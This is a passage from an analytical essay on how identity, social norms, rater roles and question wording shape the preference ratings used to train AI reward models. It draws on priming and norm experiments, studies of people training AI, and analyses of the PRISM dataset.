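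In this case the learner is missing two variables, the rater's party and the party that supports the policy. Given only the rater's party, it would predict that liberals prefer generous welfare, and it would be wrong whenever the parties swapped sides. When a rater compares two chatbot replies about a tax proposal, a reward model can take the proposal's supporters into account if the replies mention them. If the rater instead knows from the news which party supports the proposal, that support is hidden context, and the model's scores may become outdated when the party changes its position.

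### Dropping what another group has taken up

People also abandon things because a group they don't want to be associated with has adopted them. *Who Drives Divergence?* (Berger and Heath, 2008) describes a test of this at Stanford University. Research assistants sold yellow charity wristbands to 38 students in one dormitory and to 38 in another on the far side of campus. A week later they sold 36 more next door to the first dormitory, to students who took part in extra academic activities and had a reputation as geeks. Over the following week, the number of students wearing the wristband fell by 32% in the first dormitory and by 6% in the one across campus.

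Boredom is unlikely to explain the difference, because both dormitories had owned the wristbands for equally long. Residents of the first dormitory saw their academic neighbours as very different from themselves, but did not dislike them. The evidence is thin, however, because the statistical test covered only 36 people and its result was borderline significant. As Berger and Heath acknowledge, students in the first dormitory also saw more wristbands around them and may have felt that theirs was less special as a result.

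A laboratory experiment with 76 undergraduates helps show what such students might be worried about. Some read that undergraduates ate the most junk food on campus, and others read that graduate students did. They then picked snacks in what they thought was a separate study. Those who chose in front of other people took less junk food if they had read that graduate students ate the most, while those who chose alone took about the same amount either way.

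The undergraduates apparently still liked brownies but did not want others to associate them with graduate students. Cohen's students, by contrast, followed their party even when their answers went into sealed envelopes. A group can therefore affect what people think in private, or only what they are willing to do in public.

To predict who would take off the wristband, a learner would have needed data on who else had started wearing one. A label for the student's dormitory would not have helped, because the dormitory did not change. For the snacks, the learner would also have needed data on whether anyone was watching.

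### Several identities in one person

Everyone belongs to several social categories, which may prescribe different choices. *Social Identity and Preferences* (Benjamin, Choi and Strickland, 2010) builds on Akerlof and Kranton's work with a formula for the influence of one category. A person's best choice is (1 − w)x<sub>0</sub> + wx<sub>C</sub>, where x<sub>0</sub> is what they would choose if identity did not matter, x<sub>C</sub> is what the category prescribes, and the weight w rises with how strongly they identify with the category at that moment. This has the same form as the formula for the office worker's emails, with the category's prescription in place of the colleagues' average.

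The formula extends to two categories. Suppose a nurse with a young child is comparing chatbot replies about fevers, and the replies vary in medical detail from 0 to 10. Her personal preference is 5, but she thinks that a good nurse should want 9 and that a worried parent needs only 3. At work, she gives a weight of 0.5 to being a nurse, 0.1 to being a parent and 0.4 to her personal preference, so her ideal is 4.5 + 0.3 + 2 = 6.8. At home, the weights on nurse and parent swap, and her ideal falls to 4.4. If one reply has a detail level of 7 and the other has 4, she prefers the first at work and the second at home.

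She scores each reply differently in the two places. A dataset might correctly list her as a nurse and a parent each time, and a model conditioned on a community could learn what nurses or parents usually prefer, but neither would show which identity she was drawing on. The developer could add the setting as an input, as with Sen's dinner guest. That would work if the setting reliably showed which identity mattered to her, but she might read about fevers at home because she has a nursing exam the next day.

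How much this matters depends on how easily the weights change. Psychologists study this with priming, in which a small cue brings an identity to mind. Benjamin and colleagues gave 137 Harvard students a questionnaire. Half answered questions about the languages their families spoke and how long their families had lived in the United States, and the rest answered questions about meal plans and cable television. The students then chose between smaller payments now and larger ones later. Asian-American students who had answered the family questions chose the earlier payment 14 percentage points less often than those who had not. White students' choices did not change significantly.

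In a second experiment, at two other universities, the questions were about race or gender. At Temple University, one of the two, the estimated weekly interest rate that the typical black student from a long-established American family wanted for waiting fell from 23.2% to 10.9% after questions about race. Benjamin and colleagues found no such effect among black students from immigrant families, and no effect of gender on patience or willingness to take risks. When they analysed the two universities separately, the effect on black students from long-established American families was statistically significant at the other university but not at Temple.

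In the best-known study of this kind, *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results online. Each winning toss could earn them about $20. Beforehand, some answered seven questions about their jobs, while the others answered questions about matters such as how much television they watched. Those asked about their jobs reported winning 58.2% of their tosses, compared with 51.6% for the others, which is close to the honest average of 50%. Similar questions made no significant difference to 133 people in other industries or to 222 students.

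Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo repeated the task with 1,282 people on three continents, including 148 bankers in the Middle East and 620 in the Asia Pacific region (*Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, 2019). The bankers were somewhat dishonest, but questions about their jobs did not make them significantly more so. The researchers had approached 27 financial institutions, and only two commercial banks agreed to take part (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*). The original team replied that banks with a history of misconduct were probably less willing to participate. This could explain why the results differed, but it also means that the 2014 finding may apply to few banks beyond the one studied. FORRT's replication atlas lists only this attempt to repeat the 2014 study and classes it as a failure.

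Confidence in priming research has fallen more generally. In a 1996 experiment, reading words associated with old age seemed to make people walk more slowly, but a more careful repeat in 2012 found no effect when a machine timed the walking. The questions about family languages came from a 1999 study in which Asian-American women did better on a mathematics test after answering them. Two teams repeated that study in 2014. One found no effect, and the other found it only after excluding women who did not know the stereotype that Asians are good at mathematics.

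Evidence that a few questions can change someone's preferences is therefore weak, and the results on patience need repeating before anyone relies on them. But we can infer little from these failures about stronger influences. A nurse's colleagues, uniform and patients remind her of her job throughout her shift, which no short questionnaire can imitate. A developer could ask the same raters to judge the same replies at work and at home. This would show whether one score was enough for both settings, though it would not prove that identity caused any difference.

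### Does an identity term explain anything?

An economist can say that Sam's identity outweighed his taste if he plays football, and the opposite if he sings. The model fits either choice, so critics may object that the identity term only relabels his behaviour. In *Identity Economics 2016*, Kranton (2016) recalls that early critics asked where the social divisions and norms came from and how anyone could identify them in data.

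Some writers had argued that black American identity includes a norm of impatience. But when Benjamin and colleagues asked black students from long-established families about race, the students became more patient, and the researchers concluded that the norm must favour patience. They say that they took the theory as given and inferred the norms from people's responses. With that approach, a change in either direction would have fitted the theory, and no change could have meant that the norm matched what people already wanted.

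Akerlof and Kranton had a similar problem with a telephone survey about a male carpenter who teased a new female colleague. Of the 70 households that took part, 84% thought it at least somewhat likely that he felt less masculine when a woman did his job. The same percentage thought he might be afraid that he and his friends could no longer joke around.

Researchers can sometimes test an explanation based on identity by measuring the identity before they see the choices, or by changing what the group prescribes. Cohen did both. He knew the students' politics in advance and randomly assigned which party was said to support each policy. If the party labels had made no difference, his explanation would have been wrong.

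There is also historical evidence. Kranton cites a study of American mothers who went out to work during the Second World War, when the military draft had taken many men away. Their sons tended to marry women who had jobs, which suggests that families pass on ideas about women's work. Another study found that Germans more exposed to the Nazi school curriculum as children were more likely to hold antisemitic beliefs as adults.

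Other evidence is less decisive. According to Akerlof and Kranton, about two-thirds of either American women or American men would have had to change jobs in 1970 for the sexes to be evenly spread across occupations. That figure had barely changed since the start of the century, but by 1990 it had fallen to 53%. They attribute much of the fall to changing ideas about what men and women should do. Changes in law, education and technology could also have contributed, and Kranton accepts that changes in norms are difficult to separate from other changes at the same time.

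The objection therefore applies to some uses of identity more than others. A developer who infers raters' identities from their ratings, and then uses those identities to explain the same ratings, has explained nothing. The developer would learn more by asking raters which groups matter to them and what those groups expect, and then predicting how their ratings will change when a party reverses its position or another group adopts a style. If the predictions failed, the developer would have reason to drop the identity term from the model.

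## Preferences governed by norms and roles, including the role of rater

People also follow rules that have nothing to do with the groups they identify with. Strangers in a post office queue may share no party, class or profession, but most prefer to wait their turn. This preference depends on what they expect of one another, and many would stop waiting if everyone else began pushing to the front. Other preferences come with a role, a social position with expectations attached, such as juror, parent or nurse. People paid to compare chatbot replies also have a role, and their answers depend on what they think the job requires.

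### Norms and commitments

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule of behaviour that enough people know about and prefer to follow on two conditions. They must believe that enough other people follow the rule (an empirical expectation), and that enough other people expect them to follow it and may punish them if they don't (a normative expectation). Someone in a queue who believes both things will wait, but she may push in if she stops believing either. A norm can therefore exist while nobody obeys it, as long as enough people would obey it if they expected others to.

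Many regular behaviours don't meet this definition. Most people carry an umbrella when it rains, but they would do so whatever anyone else did or thought. Drivers keep to the same side of the road as other drivers mainly to avoid a crash, and would do so even if nobody disapproved of driving on the other side.

Preferences that depend on a norm are socially conditional, and a learner needs data on both empirical and normative expectations to predict them. In *Do the Right Thing: But Only If Others Do So* (2009), Bicchieri and Erte Xiao told people who were dividing money with a stranger what most earlier participants had done, what most of them thought people ought to do, or both. When the two messages conflicted, people tended to follow what others had done. A rater's opinion about what people ought to do may therefore be a poor guide to what the rater would do. Expectations can also be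 wrong. Many of the men in Riyadh held a false normative expectation, underestimating how many of their neighbours approved of women working.

Some people keep their place in the queue even when everyone around them pushes in. Amartya Sen discussed motives of this kind in *Rational Fools* (1977), where he distinguished sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture makes someone feel ill and they act to stop it, their motive is sympathy, because their own welfare is at stake. If hearing about it doesn't make them worse off, but they think torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, their motive is commitment. Sen defines commitment as choosing an option that one believes will leave one worse off than another available option would.

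When people act out of commitment, their choices are no longer a reliable guide to what is good for them. Suppose a nurse without children volunteers to work every Christmas Day so that her colleagues can be with theirs, even though she would be happier at home. A learner could predict her choices perfectly and still be wrong to infer that she enjoys working at Christmas. An assistant that relied on this inference to manage her diary might volunteer her for New Year's Eve as well.

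Sen objects to treating every choice as serving the chooser's own interests, because the claim that people serve their own interests would then be true however they behaved. His objection applies to an economist who could say that the nurse works to avoid feeling guilty, and add guilt to her utility function. Her motive would be clearer if she were offered the chance to stay at home with the certainty that she would never think about the rota again. If guilt were her only reason for working, she would accept.

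### Measuring what people think is appropriate

Choices alone rarely show how much of someone's behaviour a norm explains. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber (2013) proposed a way to measure the norm separately. Participants read about a situation and rate each possible action on a four-point scale from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate. The researchers then pick one action at random and pay a bonus to anyone whose rating matches the most common one. This gives participants a reason to report what they think is the shared view instead of their own. For example, someone who sees nothing wrong with keeping all of a sum they could share, but expects most people to disapprove, does best to answer "inappropriate".

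Krupka and Weber convert the ratings to numbers between −1 and 1 and write the utility of an action a as

$$u(a) = V(\pi(a)) + \gamma N(a)$$

Here π(a) is the money the person gets from the action, and V is how much they value that money. N(a) is how appropriate people think the action is, and γ is how much this person cares about acting appropriately.

Suppose a woman can either keep £10 or split it equally with a stranger. She values each pound at one point, and her γ is 4. If people rate keeping everything at −0.8 and splitting at 0.8, keeping is worth 10 − 3.2 = 6.8 points and splitting is worth 5 + 3.2 = 8.2, so she splits the money. Now suppose she had to work for the £10. People may think it more acceptable to keep money one has earned. If their rating of keeping everything rises to 0, keeping is worth 10 points and she keeps it all. A learner that saw only her choices might infer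 that she had become more selfish, although γ is still 4. Across several versions of this game, Krupka and Weber found that people's willingness to follow the norm stayed about the same, and that changes in the norm helped to explain changes in what they did.

The method has a weakness when people misjudge each other's views. If most people privately approved of something but thought that most others disapproved, each would earn the bonus by calling it inappropriate. Their answers would correctly measure what they expected of one another, but not what they themselves thought.

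### What people expect of a model acting for them

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, used this method to study language models that make decisions on someone's behalf. They asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom to rate the eleven ways of dividing £10 in whole pounds in a dictator game, where one player divides the money and the other has no say. About half rated a person's decisions, and the rest rated those of a language model to which the person had delegated the task.

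Participants in both groups thought that an equal split was the most appropriate. But ratings for eight of the eleven divisions were lower when a model had made the decision, by between 0.10 and 0.21 on the scale from −1 to 1. There was no significant difference when the recipient got £8 or more. The equal split was rated about 0.20 lower, as large a drop as for most of the stingy divisions, so some participants may have objected to delegating the decision, whatever the model decided.

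In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it would be to reject each offer in an ultimatum game, in which the recipient can reject the offer and leave both players with nothing. They thought it about as appropriate for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf as for the person to do it. Their ratings of rejecting a low offer also didn't differ significantly between offers made by a person and offers made by a model. But they rated rejecting an offer of over half the money 0.12 to 0.17 more appropriate if a model had made it.

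Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people think a model should not be mean when the other player has no say, and should not be too generous with the money of the person it works for. A common formula for norms, which they take from Fehr and Schurtenberger, would not capture both halves of this:

$$u = \begin{cases} x - \gamma (c - c^*)^2 & \text{if } c < c^* \\ x & \text{if } c \ge c^* \end{cases}$$

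Here x is the player's money, c is how cooperative the player is, and c\* is the level of cooperation the norm requires. The player loses utility for falling short of the norm but not for exceeding it. Krupka and Weber's N(a) can take any shape, so it can represent a norm against giving too much as well as one against giving too little.

These are judgments about imagined games, and people may behave differently when they play. Niszczota and Antoniou cite a 2025 experiment in which players were less likely to reject a generous offer if it came from an AI, the opposite of what their own ratings suggest. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that people facing an AI partner made decisions that reduced payoffs in all five games it covers.

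The ratings are still a reason for developers to be cautious. A man may think it acceptable to keep £6 of the £10 himself but find it embarrassing if his assistant kept £6 for him. A learner trained on his own choices would then learn the wrong rule for dividing money on his behalf, even if it predicted those choices perfectly.

### Judging a good answer

A teacher may give top marks to an essay in favour of a policy she hates, because she is judging how good it is as an essay. Philosophers call this a judgment of goodness of a kind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that raters mostly make such judgments. When a developer asks how well a reply follows the user's instructions, the rater reports whether it is a good answer for that task, which may not be the answer the rater would like to receive.

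The teacher is not falsifying her preferences in Kuran's sense, because she would give the essay the same mark in secret and never claimed to agree with it. Anonymity can remove the influence of an audience, but to learn what she wants to read, somebody would have to ask her a different question.

What people would enjoy using can differ widely from what they think a company should offer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking people whether they would enjoy a language model that could generate copyrighted short stories. Most might say yes, and many of the same people might also say that, considering the law and the writers, no company should offer one. Both answers are sincere, but a developer who collected only the first and treated it as a judgment about what the model ought to do would make a mistake that no amount of extra data could correct.

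The gaps between scores also mean something different when raters judge how good a reply is of its kind. Suppose raters pick the more grammatical of two replies 95% of the time, and also pick a reply that warns of a dangerous drug interaction over one that doesn't 95% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula gives both pairs a gap of about three points. The gaps are equal because raters found both comparisons easy, but the warning matters far more to the patient. Training a system to raise these scores gives the warning no extra weight.

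Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a reward model trained on raters' judgments about a particular task can be a reasonable guide within that task but is unlikely to work well outside it. For example, raters who were asked about homework help have given little information about how much of it a child should have.

The distinction is less sharp in practice than the teacher's case suggests. People broadly agree on what makes a good kitchen knife, but not on what makes a good wedding speech. A rater choosing between a funny speech and a moving one may have no shared standard to apply, and may pick the one they would rather hear. The standard is still social, because nobody could say what a good wedding speech is without mentioning weddings. A rater's answer can therefore combine personal taste with a judgment that depends on a shared practice, but the dataset records only which speech the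 rater chose.

### Teaching the machine

Raters usually know that an AI will learn from their answers, and some may try to teach it something. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested this with the ultimatum game. In the first experiment, 213 people each played 24 rounds as the recipient. Half the offers came from other people and half from an AI, and they ranged from $1 to $6 out of $10. Participants received 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round.

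The researchers told about half of the participants that their choices would train an AI, which they would meet in a later session with larger bonuses. These participants saw a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder. They rejected offers of $1 to $3 more often than the control group, although turning down $3 could cost them 15 cents. There was no such difference for offers of $4 to $6.

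People training the AI might have rejected unfair offers so that it would later make them better ones. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment with 335 people and told one group that only other people would face the AI they trained. This group still rejected more unfair offers than the control group, and about as many as the people who expected to face the AI themselves.

The webcam picture makes these results harder to interpret. The control group never saw it, and it may have made participants who were training the AI feel watched and act in ways they thought an observer would approve of. The effect could therefore come partly from feeling watched and only partly from the role of teacher. Telling people about the training without showing them a camera would help separate the two.

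Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report five studies based on the same game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU. Across the studies, people who thought they were training an AI changed their behaviour to make its proposals fairer, whether or not they could benefit. The researchers later invited participants to play again and told them their choices would no longer train anything. Those who had trained the AI kept behaving as if they were training it, which the researchers interpret as a new habit.

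Suppose a man normally accepts an offer of $2 73% of the time, but only 50% of the time when he is training an AI. A learner with only the training data would give accepting and rejecting the same score. An assistant that used those scores to bargain for him would turn down money he usually takes. The developer could not correct for this from the training data, because most raters always know that an AI is learning from them. Collecting more of his choices after the job ends might not help either, if he keeps the habit of rejecting more offers.

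Other kinds of rating work may also change the people who do it. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people who labelled examples of social influence became faster and more confident, and they began to notice that what they had learned affected them outside the job. They were learning a skill, so this is only a loose parallel to the bargaining game. Still, it suggests that a developer who hires the same raters for a year should not assume that their judgment will stay the same.

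The motive behind the change is uncertain. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, told WashU that participants may not have felt a strong duty to make AI more ethical, and that the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) examined this by having the AI learn instead to respond to proposals in a later session, where some participants would make the proposals. A calculating participant would accept low offers to earn money immediately and train the AI to accept low offers later.

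Across three experiments, participants rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train AI. The result is evidence against calculated self-interest, but it doesn't show that participants acted without thinking. Someone who had thought carefully and wanted AI systems to promote fairness would also have rejected the low offers.

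In the ultimatum game, an equal split is an obvious fair outcome to teach, and teaching it costs the player a few cents. A rater choosing between two emails has no such target. If raters do try to teach chatbots, the effect is probably strongest on subjects where they already have firm views about how a machine should behave, such as politics or medical advice.

### Three jobs for a rater

Raters need to understand their role to perform it well. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three possible roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases that the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority to decide how the system should behave, because they represent the wider population.

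Suppose a rater called Fiona has to say whether a joke about a miserly Scotsman is offensive. She is Scottish and tired of such jokes. Company policy counts all jokes about national stereotypes as offensive, but she knows that most people would find this one harmless.

| Fiona's job | How she should decide | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | Apply the company's policy | Offensive |
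| Give evidence about the community | Estimate what most people would think | Not offensive |
| Exercise authority | Decide for herself, as a member of the public, where the limit should be | Whichever she honestly decides, within reason |

A rater's irritation at a chatbot's joke is irrelevant if her job is to apply the company's policy, and only weak evidence if her job is to predict the public's view. It may count if she has the authority to decide what the chatbot should say, though she could still decide that it should be free to tell jokes she dislikes. Whether she should mark the joke "offensive" therefore depends on which job she has been given, which the word itself doesn't specify.

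A rater's role also determines what the designers may do if they disagree with her. If she was applying their judgment on their behalf, they can overrule her, because they know their own minds better than she does. If she was giving evidence, they would be irrational to ignore it, although better evidence could outweigh it. If they had given her authority to decide, overruling her would defeat the purpose of asking. Coyne accepts that a single rater has no such authority, but thinks a group of raters could have it if its members were randomly chosen or representative and the company had agreed to be bound by them. Few companies have met either condition. OpenAI, for example, chose InstructGPT's raters partly for their agreement with the researchers.

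The usual checks on raters' work suit only some of these jobs. Comparing raters' answers with answers the designers wrote makes sense if raters are extending the designers' judgment. Measuring how often raters agree makes sense if they are all trying to report the same fact, such as a safe dose of a medicine, but much less sense if they represent a public that disagrees. If 30% of raters call Fiona's joke offensive, a developer who wants the company's view could treat those ratings as mistakes, while one who wants the community's view would need to include them in the result.

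A rater can sometimes combine roles. Coyne borrows the example of a jury from the philosopher David Estlund. People have reason to accept a verdict both because juries tend to reach the truth and because their members are chosen at random, so a verdict can be evidence and have authority at the same time. If designers want raters to apply the community's standard instead of the designers' own, a rater also extends the designers' judgment by reporting what the community thinks. But raters can't have independent authority if the company drops those who disagree with it.

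Coyne finds that developers seldom make the rater's job clear. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, yet their instructions told raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without explaining whose standard of harm to use. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2022 that they had mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Coyne classes this as asking raters for evidence, but notes that the researchers also discussed hard cases with the raters in a chat channel, which would have mixed the researchers' own views into the ratings.

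He calls the likely result fragmentation, in which different raters do different jobs without knowing it. Suppose raters compare the joke with a bland reply. Those applying company policy score the joke two points lower and choose it 12% of the time. Those estimating public opinion score it one point higher and choose it 73% of the time. Those deciding for themselves are evenly divided. If the three groups are the same size, raters choose the joke in 45% of all comparisons, and the reward model scores it 0.2 points below the bland reply. This score reflects neither the company's standard nor the public's, and it would change if a few more raters read the instructions differently.

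Coyne suggests that confusion about whose standard to apply may partly explain why raters often disagree. He doesn't test the idea, and carelessness or real differences of opinion could produce the same disagreement. A developer could find out fairly easily by asking raters, after each batch, whose standard they had applied.

### Changing the display or the question

Researchers can't easily tell how much a rater's answers depend on the way a developer asks for them, because nobody knows the rater's underlying preferences. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, avoided this difficulty by teaching everyone the same reward. Participants learned a simple game in which a vehicle makes deliveries on a grid. They lost one point for each move, gained one for a coin and gained 50 for reaching the destination. They then compared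 pairs of short routes.

Suppose one vehicle picks up several coins while driving away from the destination, and another drives straight towards the destination without reaching it. The first has more points so far, but the second has made better decisions. Two people who both want the highest final score could disagree about which route to prefer, because one counts the points collected along the route and the other considers where the route leads. Most preference-learning algorithms for tasks of this kind assume that people count the points.

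Three experiments tested ways to steer people's answers. In one, people saw either each path's points or a figure for how far its decisions fell short of the best possible ones. In another, people were trained to work out one of these figures for themselves. Both methods moved choices clearly towards the measure people had seen or learned. The third experiment changed only the question. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes", rather than which path people preferred, moved choices slightly towards the points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making made no significant difference.

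In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, the researchers asked some people which path they would "prefer to start with". They hoped the question would draw attention to the outcome, lucky or unlucky, but it moved people significantly towards judging the quality of the decisions.

Everyone had learned the same reward, so differences between the groups came from how they turned that reward into a choice. A learner that assumed people were counting points when they were judging decisions would infer the wrong reward, even from honest, attentive answers. The groups were small, with about 40 people each for the displays and nine or ten for the training and wording. The tasks also differed from most chatbot rating, where people usually compare single replies rather than sequences of moves. The experiments are good evidence that how people are asked can change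 the preferences they express, but they can't show how large the effect is for chatbot replies.

### Can careful instructions fix the role?

A developer could reply that these problems call for better instructions. If Fiona were asked which answer best fits company policy, she would know what to do. Coyne offers wording for the other jobs, such as asking whether most people would find an output offensive, or whether the system should be able to produce it. The experiments with the delivery game partly support this reply, because training changed how people answered even in groups of ten. Once every rater is answering the same question, the developer also knows what the scores measure. Better instructions are a good answer to fragmentation, and most developers could probably do much more to improve theirs with little effort.

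Training is harder to rely on when the task keeps changing. A rater may go from a wedding speech to computer code to a medical question within an hour, and each has its own standard. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to evaluate decisions in the delivery game and then gave them a new game with spaceships. This training did not carry over significantly, although training in counting points did. Participants may have been tired, or they may have already judged decisions without being taught.

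People also follow the same instructions differently. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked labels suggested by an AI, a task with right and wrong answers. Those with more negative attitudes to AI corrected more of the suggestions, including some that were right, but were more accurate overall. More than half of the annotators did not answer the survey about attitudes, so the pattern may not hold for everyone. Still, if attitudes affect a task with correct answers, instructions are unlikely to cancel their effect on judgments of whether a joke is offensive.

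Raters learn their role from more than the instructions. If a company asks for the community's view but stops hiring people who disagree with its staff, raters have good reason to guess what the staff think. Coyne calls this self-defeat, since one part of the process works against another. Paying raters for matching the most common answer, as Krupka and Weber do, would better encourage them to report the community's view, but it would be a bad incentive for a rater with authority, who should sometimes disagree with the majority. Raters will also know they are training an AI however the instructions are worded, although a developer could at least tell them not to try to improve its behaviour and check whether that changes their answers.

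Even perfect instructions would only settle which question raters answer. If Fiona applies the company's policy without mistakes, her answers show what the policy is, but not whether users would enjoy the joke or ought to be able to hear it. Someone at the company chose that question, and a reward model trained on her answers will reflect that choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have raters apply the norms of a good assistant, but other people could defend using the company's policy or the user's wishes, and clearer instructions would not resolve that disagreement.

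Developers could measure how much the question they ask raters matters by giving the same pairs of replies to four randomly chosen groups. One group would apply company policy, another would predict what most people think, a third would decide what the system should do, and a fourth would say which reply they would want for themselves. If the resulting reward models were nearly identical, the rater's role would make little practical difference for replies of that kind. If the models ranked the replies differently, developers would need to store the instructions with every answer and stop describing all four sets of answers as people's preferences.

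## What the data behind reward models show about groups and context

Few developers publish enough detail to show whether a rater's group or situation affected their answers. PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, is an exception because it links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Several teams have used it to study how much a rating depends on the response, the person, their demographic group and the occasion. Their results cast doubt on the idea that people have stable preferences that a system can learn quickly, and also on the idea that demographic groups explain the differences.

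### Who took part in PRISM

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 online workers born in 75 countries. They matched about 300 people in Britain and 300 in the United States to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. All participants spoke English, and the sample as a whole was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

Participants first answered questions about themselves, including their education, ethnicity and religion. They wrote a few sentences about how an AI should behave, then used sliders to rate the importance of qualities such as creativity and safety. On average they rated factual and helpful answers at nearly 90 out of 100, but gave only 54 to an AI reflecting their own values or culture, and differed widely on that rating.

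Most participants then held six conversations with chatbots: two about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered the opening message in about 50 words each. The participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and continued with the model they had rated highest. The researchers did not define a good reply, so participants applied their own standards instead of a company's.

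PRISM has no information about participants' friends or colleagues, what participants thought others would approve of, or which of their identities they had in mind. It is therefore a much better test of demographic labels than of other kinds of social influence.

### What people say they want and what they reward

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared PRISM participants' stated priorities with the replies they rated highly. The analysis covered 29,347 replies to opening messages, rated by 1,396 people. It compared only replies to the same message, so the person and the request were the same in each comparison.

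Of the twelve features measured, length had the largest effect on a reply's score, though the survey had not asked about length. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with a score 5.6 points higher, after allowing for which model wrote the reply, where it appeared on the screen and its other measured features. The same increase in relevance to the message went with a score 3.7 points higher, and in refusals and disclaimers with a score 2.1 points lower. The model, the screen position and the twelve features together explained about 26% of the variation in scores among replies to the same message.

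People's stated priorities poorly predicted how much weight they gave these features in their ratings. Chen and colleagues devised a text measure for each of seven qualities, such as a count of cautious phrases for safety. If stated priorities predict ratings, people who say they care more about safety should give more weight to cautious phrases. Across the seven qualities, the average extra weight was 0.09 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

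The link was stronger when the researchers replaced the text measures with other people's opinions. They used half the participants to estimate how creative, safe or factual each model seemed, then examined the other half's ratings. People who ranked creativity high among their priorities tended to favour models that others found creative. The average extra weight rose to 0.93 points. It disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong quality, so the participants were doing more than rewarding models that everyone liked.

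Someone who asks for safe replies may sincerely want them, even if a count of cautious phrases doesn't capture what they mean by safe. Part of the improvement could come from averaging many people's opinions, which removes noise that remains in a measure of a single reply. The effect is also small compared with that of length.

More specific statements were more useful. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave less weight to length in their other conversations, including later ones. A developer who wants to know how long answers to a user should be would probably do better to ask about length than about general priorities.

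### What a personal history adds

People seem to differ consistently in how much they reward length. Chen and colleagues estimate that the weight people give to length has a standard deviation of about three-quarters of its average. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter replies, other things being equal.

Identifying these people is much harder. The median participant had only six conversations. When the researchers randomly split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights from each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.02. They then simulated participants who did differ by the estimated amounts, and the correlations were still below 0.05. So the low correlation in the real data does not show that people lack stable preferences.

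Chen and colleagues also tested whether personal information helped to predict which of two replies a participant would rate higher. A model that treated everyone alike was right for 65.8% of pairs. They then changed one thing at a time:

| Change to the model | Effect on accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Add the person's written feedback from other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add which models the person liked in other conversations | +0.13 |
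| Add feature weights estimated from the person's other ratings | −0.02 |
| Add stated priorities, combined with the text measures | −0.23 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Add no personal information, but fit more complex patterns shared by everyone | +1.11 |

In 1,000 pairs, using the best personal information would correct about one prediction, and using the better shared model would correct eleven. Adding demographics would make five or six more predictions wrong. Extra information can reduce accuracy when a model picks up chance patterns among the people it learns from that don't hold for new people.

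*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the use of personal information in chatbots. In September 2025, 530 of the original participants returned to compare four versions of Meta's Llama model without knowing which was which. The first was the standard version. The researchers trained the second on everyone's PRISM ratings together, and the third on the same ratings with a separate adjustment for each participant. The fourth received a written description of the participant, containing either demographics alone or demographics and a summary of their earlier conversations.

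After seeing one reply from each version, participants preferred the individually adjusted one 31.8% of the time, the one trained on pooled ratings 28.5%, the standard version 22.0%, and the one with the written description 17.7%. The difference between the top two was borderline statistically significant. After full conversations, participants still rated the individually adjusted version about 1.5 points higher out of 100, but they were not significantly more likely to rank it first.

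Most of the benefit therefore came from training on a varied group of people, and little from adjusting to each person. The pooled version may also have adapted to individuals a little, because different people ask different questions. The poor result for written descriptions is weaker evidence than it looks, because the replies in that condition were the shortest, and participants' choices no longer showed a significant penalty once the researchers controlled for length.

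The participants' stated preferences had changed little in two years. When shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although 47% edited it. Some may have agreed because the words were their own. Asking participants to answer the question again before showing them their old answers would have given stronger evidence of stability.

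### Whether demographic labels help

Groups in PRISM did differ on average. When Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models in the original study, Mistral 7B came seven places higher among participants from Africa than in the overall ranking, while a Llama model came seven places lower among those from Asia. These differences are hard to interpret, because even random samples of 100 participants gave noisy rankings of the leading models. Groups also asked about different things, with older participants, for example, more likely to discuss elections and travel. A model can therefore do badly with a group because it lacks information about that group's favourite subjects.

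A difference between groups can matter a lot to a developer but barely help predict what one person wants. Suppose 55% of one group prefer reply A to reply B, and 45% of another group do. A developer who consults only the first group will choose A, and most of the second group will get the reply they like less. But someone who uses the group label to guess a person's preference will be right only 55% of the time.

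Kirk and colleagues found a real case of the developer's problem when they simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everybody. When all 100 were white Americans, the average American did at least as well as when a representative sample chose, but non-white Americans did worse. No choice could have pleased everyone, since even the most popular model was the favourite less than half the time when Americans compared it with three others.

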